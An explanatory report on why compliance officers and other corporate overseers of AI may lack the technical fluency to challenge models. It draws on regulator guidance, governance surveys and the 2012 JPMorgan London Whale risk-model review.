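# Compliance officers without technical fluency as a failure point in AI oversight

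## Who oversees AI inside a company that uses it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to monitor an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Banks, insurers, hospitals and drug makers use AI to measure risk, decide claims, flag sick patients and draft documents, and someone on the staff has to answer for the results. That person is often a compliance officer, who makes sure the company follows laws, rules and its own policies, or someone from the risk, audit, legal or quality department. These overseers tend to know the rules well but may lack technical fluency, which here means the ability to interpret a model's outputs, test results and error patterns well enough to dispute them. Technical fluency in this sense does not require being able to build the model.

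In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks, and they judge its effectiveness by how much rarer and less severe harm becomes. By that standard, a company can appoint overseers, train them and file their reports, and still lack effective oversight if the same errors keep reaching customers.

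The EU's AI Act distinguishes the company that makes an AI system from the company that uses it. Article 3 defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. It defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is a deployer, and the software firm that sold it is the provider. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both. This matters for oversight because the provider knows how it built and tested the system, while the deployer knows the patients, borrowers or applicants, and each may know little of what the other knows.

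### Who does the checking

Large companies commonly divide control among three lines. The first line is the business unit that runs an activity and owns its risks. The second line consists of the risk and compliance functions, which advise, monitor and challenge the business unit. The third line, internal audit, checks both and answers to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, publishes the standard description of this arrangement and issued a new version on 8 July 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*). The revision kept the core structure (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*).

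Within the second line, compliance staff check whether the company follows laws and policies. Risk staff estimate what could go wrong, how much it would cost and whether the company has set sensible limits. Quality staff check that products and procedures meet their specifications, and US drug manufacturing rules make a quality unit responsible for approving procedures, specifications and batches. The IIA counted both compliance and quality assurance as second-line work in the position paper that the 2026 statement replaced. It added that such roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines. A compliance officer who objects to an AI system is therefore objecting to a decision by management, which includes that officer.

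Model validation is a more specialised job, and banks have developed it furthest. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), validators examine whether a model's design and assumptions are sound, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and monitor whether it still performs as customers and markets change. This work requires modelling expertise. Internal auditors generally do not repeat it, but check whether the validation was rigorous and whether staff followed the policy. An auditor who cannot follow the validators' reasoning can confirm that they finished on time and signed the form, but cannot judge the quality of their work. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI (systems that write text or carry out tasks by themselves), so a bank has to base its controls for those tools on its own broader risk practices. A hospital or mid-sized employer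 may have no validators at all, which leaves the technical questions to compliance staff or the seller.

### One hiring tool, three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues classify oversight by what the overseer watches, rather than by the overseer's place in the company, as the three lines do. In real-time oversight, someone checks individual outputs and can change or stop them before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight covers the system's behaviour over many cases. For example, a designer might notice that accuracy is gradually falling and retrain the model. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. A hospital compliance officer, for instance, might use patients' reports to order such retraining.

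Gaube and colleagues follow a hypothetical hiring tool through all three layers. Applicants record videos of themselves answering interview questions. One module transcribes the speech, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, rates each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100 percent. One known weakness is that poor audio garbles the transcript, especially when the applicant's first language is not English, and this can lower the score for reasons unrelated to the job.

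Suppose an applicant with a strong accent records her answers on a cheap microphone. The hiring manager, who is in the real-time layer, has her video, her score and a warning tool that shows the audio quality and the rate of wrongly transcribed words. The manager is trained to judge applicants and read the score. If the warning appears, the manager can ignore the score and assess her answers directly. The warning tool does not show whether the same problem is affecting hundreds of other applicants.

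A technician in the systemic layer has a dashboard of benchmarks and fairness measures, tracks how scores change for different groups of applicants, and can warn colleagues or switch off the scoring module. But the technician is trained in technical benchmarks, not in telling a good interview answer from a bad one.

The compliance officer receives reports from the manager and the technician and decides whether the problem they describe is a matter of fairness. The officer can also switch the module off and propose a remedy. Gaube and colleagues list no dashboard or warning tool for the compliance layer. Their general definition has compliance overseers monitoring the task as it happens, but in the hiring example the officer relies on what other people report. If the manager hurries past the warning and the technician takes the gap between groups for noise, the officer has nothing to assess.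 When the researchers wrote down the roles and decision thresholds for this example, they also noticed that two designated overseers could both fail to take responsibility, since each may assume that the other is watching.

A manager with many applications to review is likely to hurry. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has studied how employers use AI in hiring. Its *Key findings* include the example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 early-career roles. One manager would need more than 800 hours to read them all at five minutes each.

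### Four kinds of knowledge

"Lack of technical knowledge" covers several different gaps, which the hiring example helps distinguish. An overseer may know the subject matter, the statistics of error, how the model works, or the rules, but few people know all four.

Subject-matter knowledge lets an overseer judge a single output, which might otherwise look right when it is wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the examples of a system that looks for disease in MRI scans and one that scores mortgage applicants. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says that effective oversight of such systems may be possible only for someone with expertise in radiology or finance.

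Error statistics describe how often a system fails, in which direction and for whom, which nobody can learn from a single case. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 suitable applicants are native English speakers, and that the tool wrongly rejects 5 percent of them and 20 percent of the other 100. That makes 45 plus 20 wrongful rejections, an overall error rate of 6.5 percent. A compliance officer who receives only the overall figure may find it acceptable, and will not learn that the tool wrongly rejects non-native speakers at four times the rate of native speakers. A technically fluent officer would ask for the rate in each group. Understanding error statistics also includes knowing which errors do more harm. The EDPS contrasts a blocked legitimate payment, which annoys a bank customer, with a missed breast cancer, which may kill a patient.

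Knowing how a system works helps a person explain its errors. Someone who knows that the hiring score depends on a transcript will suspect the microphone when scores are bad. Without that knowledge, a person can still count the bad scores but will have trouble predicting the next ones or choosing a repair. The gap extends beyond compliance staff. The largest models have billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the EDPS notes that even experts find their internal workings hard to interpret.

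The rules determine which findings amount to a violation. UK data protection law treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and requires extra safeguards for such decisions. Most of the employers in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* believed that their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence the ICO saw indicated that the tools were making the decisions in practice. These employers could observe how their managers used the scores, but they misjudged how the law classifies that use and so had not put the safeguards in place.

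Compliance officers are normally strongest on the rules. Technical fluency mostly means understanding the statistics of error, along with enough about how the model works to know which test results to question. Ignorance of the statistics is probably more dangerous than ignorance of the workings, because an overseer can count a model's wrong outcomes without knowing how it works, and an explanation of its design does not show how often it fails.

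### Automation bias, rubber-stamping and vendor dependence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The EDPS cites an experiment, published in the journal *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions beside them. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience, even though the radiologists had the subject-matter knowledge to see the error.

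Rubber-stamping is formal human approval that involves no real review and almost never changes the outcome. The ICO describes a hiring manager whose tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but in practice studies the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, although a human clicked the button. Its test is whether the person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter it. The same manager can therefore exercise real judgment over the successful candidates and none over the rejected ones. The ICO frequently saw evidence pointing to this pattern. Its March 2026 findings rest on engagement with over 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding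 regulatory expectations*, and the ICO itself calls them a snapshot.

Automation bias and rubber-stamping often occur together, but they are different failings. A reviewer whose boss wants the queue cleared can approve outputs he distrusts.

Vendor dependence means relying on the seller of an AI system for the evidence needed to judge it. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that banks may not receive the code, data or methodology behind a product they buy, but still considers it important to validate such products. Simmons & Simmons' *AI in recruitment* summarises an ICO audit of recruitment-tool providers, which found that one provider was potentially testing its tool on the same data it had used for training, so problems of accuracy and bias went undetected. Models usually do well on data they were trained on, so an employer who asked that provider for test results could have received accurately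 reported figures that were useless for judging the tool. The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* suggests that buyers run trials and ask which demographic groups the training data covered, what bias the developer has found and how it tested for fairness. Compliance officers can ask these questions without technical skill, but they need it to judge the answers.

### Is missing knowledge the cause?

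Some well-known public failures suggest that giving companies overseers who understand the technology better would not be enough. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The Royal Statistical Society had volunteered to help review the algorithm but, according to the EDPS, met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement, while Ofqual's own external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare claims to find overpayments, staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices and in theory had the power and understanding to override them. But management rewarded volume, and many employees sent the notices out without proper review.

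Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides, which more training alone would not have changed.

In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues list four things an overseer needs: epistemic access (being able to find out what is going on), causal power over the system, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Only the first has much to do with knowledge, and it requires both receiving the evidence and being able to interpret it. A technically fluent reviewer without the test data can't judge the system any better than an untrained reviewer who has it.

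The conditions also affect one another, which makes blame hard to assign. The EDPS notes that operators who feel unqualified may defer to a system's apparent expertise even when they have the authority to overrule it, so a lack of knowledge can look like timidity. A company that gives its reviewers two minutes per case may never find out whether they understood the system.

One way to tell whether a lack of technical knowledge caused a failure is to imagine a technically fluent person in the same job, with the same hours, powers, incentives and documents. If that person would have caught the error and been able to act on it, the lack of knowledge was the cause. If not, replacing the compliance officer with a data scientist would not have prevented the harm. The failures in banking, health insurance, hospitals and drug manufacturing need to be read with this test in mind.

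## What surveys show about the people who oversee AI

Judging whether a technically fluent overseer would have done better requires knowing who holds the job now and what that person understands. Surveys show fairly well who holds the job, but their evidence on understanding is mostly what people believe about themselves or their employers. Several of the sponsors also sell products or advice to the people they surveyed.

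### Which departments get the job

In the spring of 2024 the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body for data protection professionals, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories about AI governance, meaning the policies, committees and checks by which a company controls its use of AI. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, which presents the results, has a foreword written jointly with Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software. According to the report, half of AI governance professionals work in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. Seventy-seven percent of respondents said their organization was working on AI governance, but there was no standard way of arranging the work. Large companies can split it among several roles, while smaller ones look for one person who understands AI, has experience in risk and compliance,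 and can turn legislation into usable policies.

Other IAPP research gives the privacy department a much larger share. AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* reports that 67 percent of companies give the privacy function primary responsibility for AI governance. That figure concerns which function is in charge, whereas the figure of half for four departments together concerns where the staff sit. The IAPP also reaches its respondents through the privacy profession, which Ashley Casovan, who runs its AI Governance Center, concedes "introduces a little bias". A survey of data scientists or chief risk officers might well have produced a different result.

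A third IAPP figure avoids that problem because it covers only privacy staff. According to the association's 2025–26 salary survey, 68 percent of them have taken on AI governance responsibilities. Troester-Falk cites the figure in *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk* and explains that the work often arrives as one large, unsorted assignment. The article proposes dividing it into what privacy staff can already do, what they need to learn, what belongs to another department, and what the company should buy.

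One example from the learning pile is a customer's request that a company delete her personal data. A privacy officer knows how to find the databases and vendors that hold it, but may not know to ask whether someone used it to train a model. If so, removing the data might require retraining the model or using special techniques that many vendors have not implemented at scale. Troester-Falk argues that the officer does not have to design the remedy, but has to know enough to ask what deletion means for this system and how to demonstrate it. That knowledge is close to technical fluency as defined earlier.

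The third group of tasks, technical testing, causes more trouble. Data scientists should test for bias, and security staff should test whether outsiders can manipulate the system. In many companies those teams are small, overloaded or missing, so the privacy office does their work as well. Someone without technical training can therefore end up with a technical job that nobody judged them suited to do. Casovan told AdExchanger that companies are also bringing assurance teams into AI work, and that this raises the question of how to train accountants and internal auditors to review AI systems.

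### Overseers with another job

The best recent numbers on workload come from US investment advisers, which manage clients' money. The Investment Adviser Association (2026) and two compliance consultancies, ACA Group and Yuter Compliance Consulting, surveyed compliance professionals at 411 firms online from late April through May 2026. They invited the association's members, ACA's clients and Yuter's contacts, so firms with no ties to any of the three are missing.

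Only 40 percent of the firms have a chief compliance officer with no other role, according to A-Team Insight's *AI Expands Buy-Side Compliance Remit as Resources Remain Flat*. The chief compliance officer is also chief operating officer at 19 percent of firms, general counsel at 17 percent and chief financial officer at 12 percent. Combining the compliance and operating roles is awkward for AI oversight because it puts the first and second lines of defence in one person, who may bring in a system to save labour and later have to decide whether it is safe to keep.

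These officers work in small departments. Forty-five percent of the firms employ two to five compliance staff, and another 10 percent have no dedicated compliance employee or outsource the top role. Aaron Pinnick of ACA Group said that staffing and budgets had stayed roughly flat for five or six years while duties grew. He called everything a sound compliance programme now needs "a lot of work for one person". Eighty-five percent of respondents named AI as the leading compliance issue, up 28 percentage points from 2025.

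These firms have begun with the controls that a small compliance department can write by itself. Eighty-six percent have a policy on employees' use of AI, the same share keep an inventory of approved tools, and 59 percent have a governance committee. The survey report lists validating AI outputs and overseeing outside suppliers' AI among the areas that still need improvement. Both are harder because someone has to judge evidence, and with suppliers' AI they have to obtain it first. Sixty-seven percent of the firms had difficulty getting service providers to confirm that they would report a breach of customer data within 72 hours. A small adviser that cannot get this confirmation from a large technology company will probably not get the company's test data either.

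These staffing figures deserve more trust than the opinions that follow because respondents can look up whether a compliance officer has a second job title. Still, consultancies that sell compliance services have an interest in showing that compliance departments are overstretched. Many investment advisers are small, so other industries may differ. AdExchanger reports that 48 percent of the companies in the IAPP's research lack the budget and resources to invest in governance professionals.

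### What respondents say they know

Compliance Week's *AI & Compliance Survey* (2026) collected answers from 193 leaders in compliance, ethics, risk and audit, about 30 percent of them in financial services. The survey's partner, konaAI, sells analytics software to departments like theirs. More than 83 percent of respondents use AI, but only about 25 percent have a strong governance framework.

Both numbers come from one question, "Is your organization currently using AI tools?" Respondents could answer yes with strong governance (25.5 percent), yes with moderate governance (33 percent), yes with limited governance (24.5 percent), or no. Among companies that use AI, about seven in ten rated their governance as at least moderate (31 percent strong and 40 percent moderate). This is less alarming than the headline, but respondents had to decide for themselves what "moderate" and "strong" meant.

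In the same survey, 54 percent cited a lack of AI expertise as a challenge or risk that their organisation had met "using AI tools in ethics and compliance tasks". A respondent may have chosen this answer because nobody on the team could get a due diligence tool to work properly, which is a different problem from being unable to tell whether the credit department's model treats borrowers fairly. The two problems probably go together, since people with little experience of AI in their own work will find it harder to question AI used by others. About 30 percent of the compliance teams did not use AI at all, and only 5 percent had used it for more than two years.

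The IAPP asked a question closer to oversight, about the challenges of delivering AI governance. Forty-nine percent of respondents chose a lack of understanding of AI and its underlying technologies, and the same share chose a lack of understanding, within the organisation, of its AI compliance obligations. If the main problem were legally trained staff who could not follow the technology, the first answer would probably be clearly more common. Respondents were also describing their organisations, so the people who did not understand AI may have been executives or product managers rather than the overseers. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* lists obstacles to reporting on AI governance separately. The most common was a lack of tangible metrics, at 61 percent, which training the overseers would not fix.

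Surveys of senior people provide even less evidence about skill. KPMG (2026), which sells consulting to large companies, surveyed 725 chief ethics and compliance officers. Sixty-eight percent felt "mixed, leaning positive" about AI, having seen more benefits than challenges, and 81 percent were confident about collaborating with their cybersecurity teams. Neither answer shows whether an officer could spot a flawed test. An officer who does not understand the systems could reasonably be confident about the collaboration because the cybersecurity team does.

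Overseers also need someone above them who can recognise a serious warning. *Boards put AI investments at risk due to lack of knowledge* (Hodge, 2026) reports on a survey by the consultancy PwC, which concluded that directors do not understand how AI works or creates value. The IAPP's respondents were less critical of their boards in 2024. In that survey, 23 percent named the board's lack of understanding of AI as an obstacle to reporting on governance, and 32 percent named its lack of understanding of AI governance. These respondents were judging directors senior to them, and some may never have attended a board discussion of AI.

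In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46 percent of UK financial firms said they partially understood the AI they used, and 34 percent said they understood it completely. The second figure is hard to take literally, because even experts find the largest models hard to interpret. Firms claiming complete understanding either used simple models or meant something weaker by the phrase. Both figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the technology has changed so much since 2024 and the regulators' next survey closed on 31 July 2026.

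### Why self-reported understanding is weak evidence

A person needs some statistical knowledge to notice a lack of it. The compliance officer who saw only the hiring tool's overall error rate could sincerely say in a survey that she understood the tool, since nothing in the report had confused her. After a good training course, she might realise how much the report had left out and rate her understanding lower. A rise in the share of companies that report a lack of expertise could therefore mean that their staff are learning.

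One respondent usually answers for a whole company, and a privacy lawyer may know about the data science team only secondhand. Respondents also have reasons to slant their answers. A compliance chief who wants more staff has a motive to report a skills gap, while a bank answering its regulator has a motive to report that it understands its models. These motives bias the results in opposite directions, so no general correction can fix the figures.

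A direct test would not be hard to design. The ICO audit described earlier found that a recruitment-tool provider was potentially testing its product on its training data. Researchers could put that fault into a realistic test report, give the report to 200 compliance officers and 200 data scientists, and count how many in each group found it. They could do the same with internal auditors and the staff who validate models at banks. None of the published results above comes from such a task. Certificates offer some evidence, because the holder has passed an exam, but recalling a syllabus is easier than finding a fault that nobody has pointed out.

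The Compliance Week survey accidentally tested respondents' knowledge of AI. Of the organisations using AI, 90 percent reported having generative AI tools, for which the questionnaire gave ChatGPT and Claude as examples, but only 51 percent reported having large language models. ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models, so at least 39 percent of these respondents selected the first option but not the second. Some may have taken the second option to mean models that a company runs itself. Others probably did not know that the categories overlap, and the questionnaire listed them as separate choices. This is thin evidence, but it does not rely on respondents rating themselves.

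Records of what reviewers do would be better evidence than opinions or vocabulary. Ethisphere, which benchmarks corporate ethics programmes, drew on responses from 134 organisations in June and July 2026 and advised compliance departments to make human review "logged, sampled, and reportable" instead of merely expected. A company that did this could at least check whether reviewers had opened the cases they approved.

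### Who profits from a skills gap

Vendors can gain from a reported lack of expertise by selling training to close the gap or software that makes the expertise seem unnecessary. In the Compliance Week report, a konaAI executive listed the skills gap among the constraints on compliance teams, then said it was "creating a strong demand for enterprise-grade, agentic AI solutions". BetaNews' *Organizations don't trust agentic AI when it comes to compliance* covers a survey by Strike Graph, which sells compliance software, and finds in it "a substantial market opportunity" for AI-powered compliance platforms. The IAPP is a non-profit, but it sells an AI governance certification to the professionals whose growing role it documents.

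None of this makes the numbers false, because a sponsor can influence a survey without inventing anything, through the choice of respondents, the answers offered and the result put in the headline. The konaAI survey also shows that carelessness can matter as much as the sponsor's interest. Its report concludes that companies will cut back on AI for training, because 58 percent use it there now and only 42 percent plan to. For communications the figures are 63 and 37 percent, for regulatory reporting about 33 and 67, and for tariffs about 20 and 80. Each pair adds up to about 100, probably because respondents had to choose between "use now" and "plan to use" for each task. A company that already uses AI for training and intends to continue would then appear only in the first figure, and the apparent cutback would come from the form of the question. This error does not help the sponsor, which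 would prefer to report growth.

### Do unchecked outputs lead to fines?

Reported fines seem to offer harder evidence than self-assessments. Hodge (2026), in *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report*, wrote in November that teams which skip checks on AI output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine. The claim appears to come from *The state of AI in regulatory compliance*, a report by the company Enhesa, because EHS Today's *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (2026) had described that report in almost the same words about three weeks earlier. Enhesa surveyed 273 senior decision-makers in compliance, risk, legal, sustainability, and environment, health and safety, all at multinational companies with at least 5,000 employees. Among teams that skip verification entirely, 37 percent reported a fine, compared with 13 percent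 of the others.

Survey respondents reported both the lack of checks and the fines. Someone willing to admit that their team never checks its AI output may also be more willing to admit a fine. A fine may also have come before the company used AI, or been for something unrelated, such as a chemical spill.

Some other feature of the companies, such as understaffing, could cause both the skipped verification and the fines. Suppose that compliance departments are either overstretched or well staffed, and that 40 percent of overstretched companies and 10 percent of well-staffed ones are fined, whether or not they check their AI. Suppose also that 90 percent of the teams that skip verification are overstretched, compared with 10 percent of the others. The fine rate is then 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 10, or 37 percent, among teams that skip verification and 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 10, or 13 percent, among the others.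 These are the published figures, yet in this example checking AI output prevents no fines. Staffing and skipping would have to be very closely linked to explain the whole difference, but a weaker link might explain part of it. Comparing companies of similar size, industry and staffing would help to separate the effects.

The size of the groups also matters. The 37 percent figure covers only teams that skip verification entirely, a narrower group than the 40 percent of surveyed teams that act on AI-generated guidance "always or often" without expert review. If only 30 of the 273 respondents skipped verification entirely, 11 fined companies would produce the 37 percent, and the usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 19 to 54 percent. The groups would still differ, but "nearly three times" would be much too precise.

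Fifty-six percent of respondents said they had already faced a negative outcome tied to unverified or incorrect AI output. This is slightly better evidence about cause, because the respondents made the link themselves and may have known the details. Only 40 percent of teams usually skipped expert review, so at least 16 percent of all teams had such an outcome even though they did not usually skip it. Their reviewers may have missed some errors, or the errors may have occurred in output that nobody reviewed.

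Checking AI output plausibly prevents some violations. But Enhesa sells AI-supported tracking of regulatory changes and promotes the quality of its data, so it benefits from worry about unreliable AI guidance. The survey is also about AI that compliance teams use for their own work, where the missing reviewer would mainly need to know the regulations. It does not compare technically fluent reviewers with others, so it cannot show that a lack of technical fluency leads to fines.

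### The complaint that oversight is too slow

Many managers worry instead that cautious risk and compliance departments delay useful AI. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, reports a finding by the consultancy EY in the United States that 47 percent of AI decision-makers know their organisation has bypassed governance processes to deploy AI faster. The pressure often comes from senior leadership, with 48 percent of respondents in the Compliance Week survey naming executives as the main driver of AI adoption and 15 percent naming the board.

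Limited technical knowledge could make this conflict worse. An officer who cannot tell a harmless tool from a risky one may treat them alike. Asking for another document is the safe choice for the officer, because people tend to blame a compliance department for allowing harm but seldom for delaying a benefit. A technically fluent officer could quickly approve a tool that summarises meeting notes and spend the time saved reviewing one that rejects loan applications. The same gap in knowledge could therefore produce both careless approvals and needless delays, possibly at the same time in one company.

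The EY figure is consistent with that account but does not establish it. Managers might bypass a review because it is slow and pointless, or bypass a sensible one because a competitor has just launched something. To tell which happened, one would need to know how long the reviews took, what they found, and how the systems that skipped them later performed.

An overseer's knowledge is irrelevant when they are bypassed, because they can't question a system they don't know exists. This can happen without anyone deciding to do it. In the Compliance Week survey, 42 percent reported unknown or unmanaged use of AI by employees, and Casovan told AdExchanger that a routine software update can add an AI agent to a product the company already uses. Most investment advisers now keep inventories of approved tools, but these would not include an employee's private chatbot account.

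## JPMorgan's 2012 risk model and the rule that banks must challenge their models

In January 2012, specialists at JPMorgan Chase reviewed and approved a new risk model, which then understated the risk of a portfolio that lost about $6 billion that year. The model used ordinary statistics rather than AI, but the case is relevant here because the reviewers were technically fluent.

The model calculated value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed only rarely over a set period. A one-day VaR of $100 million at 95 percent confidence means the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in twenty.

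Most of what outsiders know comes from two investigations. A task force of JPMorgan's own managers reported in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its findings that March. The bank had an interest in how people read the events. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), the notice to investors that accompanied the task force's report, acknowledged that regulators might take a different view of the facts. The Senate investigators mostly relied on the task force's account of the model and added emails that reveal the pressure around its approval.

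### A lower number for a growing portfolio

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. Bruno Iksil, who traded them in London, took positions so large that other traders nicknamed him the London Whale. According to Senate investigators, the portfolio's net positions grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012.

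Traders in the office thought the existing VaR model overstated their risk, and in 2011 a mathematician on their side of the business began building a replacement. He was a quantitative expert but had never built a VaR model. The task force found that he asked for more support and did not get enough.

According to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, the office exceeded its VaR limit four days in a row in January 2012. Its positions also pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Senior executives raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month, after they received an email saying that a new model would soon cut the office's VaR by 44 percent. JPMorgan Chase's July slides, *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), confirm that the bank raised the limit in anticipation of a lower VaR. At that point, reviewers had not finished assessing the new model.

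The model needed approval from the Model Review Group, a team of quantitative specialists outside the investment office. The group approved it, the office switched to it on 30 January, and reported VaR immediately fell by about half. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* puts the office's VaR for the whole first quarter at $67 million under the new model and $129 million when the bank later recalculated it with the old one. The second figure is higher than the normal limit for the entire bank. The office's VaR and the bank-wide limit are not strictly comparable, because one department's losses may coincide with another's gains, so departments' VaRs do not simply add up.

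For the first quarter of 2011, a year earlier, both methods gave the same figure, $60 million, so a reviewer who compared them only on that quarter's positions would have found nothing wrong. JPMorgan returned to the old model in May 2012, when it disclosed the losses.

### Dividing by the sum instead of the average

The new model ran on a chain of Excel spreadsheets. Someone had to fill them in by hand each time, copying and pasting data from one to the next, according to the task force's description, quoted in Henrico Dolfing's study of the case (2024). Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), published soon after the task force's findings, reported that one of the formulas also contained an error that lowered the VaR.

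The formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates. For a move from 100 to 110, that gives 10/105, or 9.5 percent. The spreadsheet instead divided by the sum of the two rates, which gives 10/210, or 4.8 percent. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the spreadsheet halved every change it calculated with this formula.

Volatility is the standard deviation of such changes, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. Halving every change therefore halves the volatility. In a simple VaR model that assumes a bell curve, the one-day VaR at 95 percent confidence is about 1.645 times the volatility times the size of the position. A $1 billion position with a daily volatility of 2 percent then has a VaR of about $33 million. The wrong formula would halve the volatility to 1 percent and the VaR to about $16 million.

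The formula error may not explain the whole drop from $129 million to $67 million, even though the drop is close to half. The task force could not establish when the error entered the spreadsheets or whether it affected every instrument, and it thought that changes in the correlations between positions would have offset part of the effect. The traders had also wanted a method that gave lower figures, so a correct version might have reduced VaR as well. Separating the effect of the error from that of the new method would require running the new model on the same positions with the formula corrected.

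Forensic Legibility's *Case 088*, an online case study, notes that people disputed whether the error was deliberate or merely convenient for the office. An accident is plausible, since it is easy to add two numbers and forget to divide by two, but people rarely search hard for a mistake that gives them the answer they wanted.

A correct VaR would not necessarily have prevented the loss. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits between January and April 2012, and *London Whale C* describes traders and their managers disregarding several of these limits. The chief investment officer ordered trading to stop only after learning on 23 March that the portfolio had breached a different limit, on how much it would lose if credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay) widened by 10 percent. The faulty model hid breaches of one limit in an office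 that was already ignoring breaches of others. Still, VaR was the measure that had been reported to the bank's top executives in January, and further breaches in February would have forced them either to raise the limit again or to ask why the portfolio was growing.

### What the specialists missed

The Model Review Group had the expertise to understand the model, but its worst omission was failing to compare the new model's results with those of the old one. According to the task force, the group thought a comparison was unnecessary because the new model was more sophisticated and so should be more accurate. A person with no training in statistics could have asked why the risk estimate had halved while the portfolio was growing. The reviewers' expertise may even have made that question easier to dismiss, since they had a technical argument for expecting the numbers to differ.

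They did run a short back-test, which compares a model's estimates with the profits and losses that followed. It covered only some of the trading days in a two-month period, because the mathematician said the office lacked the data for a longer test. Even a short back-test can detect an error this large. Over 40 trading days, losses should exceed a correct 95 percent VaR about twice. If the model reports half the true figure and daily results follow a bell curve, losses will exceed it on about one day in five, or eight days in 40. Investigating after five such days would catch the error about 93 percent of the time and raise a false alarm about 5 percent of the time, if each day's result is independent of the others. The group's test may have covered too few days, or someone may have introduced the error afterwards.

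The reviewers also depended heavily on the people they were checking, because they focused on the method and on test results that the investment office had submitted. After approval, the mathematician who had built the model also operated it, while reporting to the trading side. The task force found frequent changes to formulas and code, with too little control over them. The January approval was therefore weak evidence that the spreadsheet was still sound after its developer had edited it.

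The group described the process of running the model by hand as "error prone" and approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate it. The office never did, and neither the group nor the office's own risk staff followed up. The task force found that the risk staff saw themselves as consumers of the model rather than as responsible for how it worked.

Pressure probably contributed. The office wanted approval quickly because it was over its limit, and the task force found some evidence that the reviewers sped up their work and may have been more willing to overlook operational flaws. There is less evidence that they lacked the power to refuse. Their approval was required, and they could attach conditions to it. Neither investigation describes executives overruling an objection from the group. The reviewers may have assumed a refusal would fail because senior management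 already expected a lower VaR, or they may have believed in the model.

Weak testing and reliance on the developer explain most of this failure, and time pressure made both worse. The earlier test was whether a technically fluent person in the same job would have caught the error. Here the reviewers were technically fluent and still missed it, so a lack of knowledge among them was not the main cause.

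Other parts of the bank had less knowledge. According to JPMorgan Chase's notice to investors, the board committee that reviewed the losses recommended that internal audit add staff with risk expertise and examine the risk management function more systematically. Internal audit, the third line of defense, may have been less able than the second line to notice a superficial review. Most of the committee's other recommendations concerned reporting and influence. It wanted the board's risk committee to receive regular reports on model approvals and breaches of major limits, and to agree to any hiring or firing of the chief risk officer.

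The bank also recovered pay from those most directly involved, and the board halved the chief executive's compensation for the year to $11.5 million. Regulators fined the bank $1.02 billion in 2013, by Henrico Dolfing's count. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates US national banks, imposed $300 million of that for failings in oversight, governance and risk management.

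### Effective challenge

On 4 April 2011, almost ten months before JPMorgan adopted the new model, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk, known to bankers as SR 11-7. Its guiding principle is effective challenge, "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. The regulators wrote that effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

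Reviewers have stronger incentives to look for faults when they work separately from the model's developers and when the bank's pay and culture reward criticism. Competence means the technical knowledge and modelling skill to analyse and criticise the model. Influence comes from formal authority, standing within the bank and support from senior management. Without it, a reviewer can identify a real fault and fail to get it corrected.

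The Model Review Group had the competence, but its incentives were mixed. It was outside the investment office but relied on test results from that office, which badly wanted approval. *Case 088* locates the main structural problem in this part of the process, because the unit whose risk the model measured could propose a new way of measuring it. Business units often have good reasons to propose a better model, but when the proposal also relieves a breached limit, a reviewer should ask for more evidence than usual, and the group accepted less than usual. As for influence, the reviewers obtained a promise of automation but never checked whether the office had kept it.

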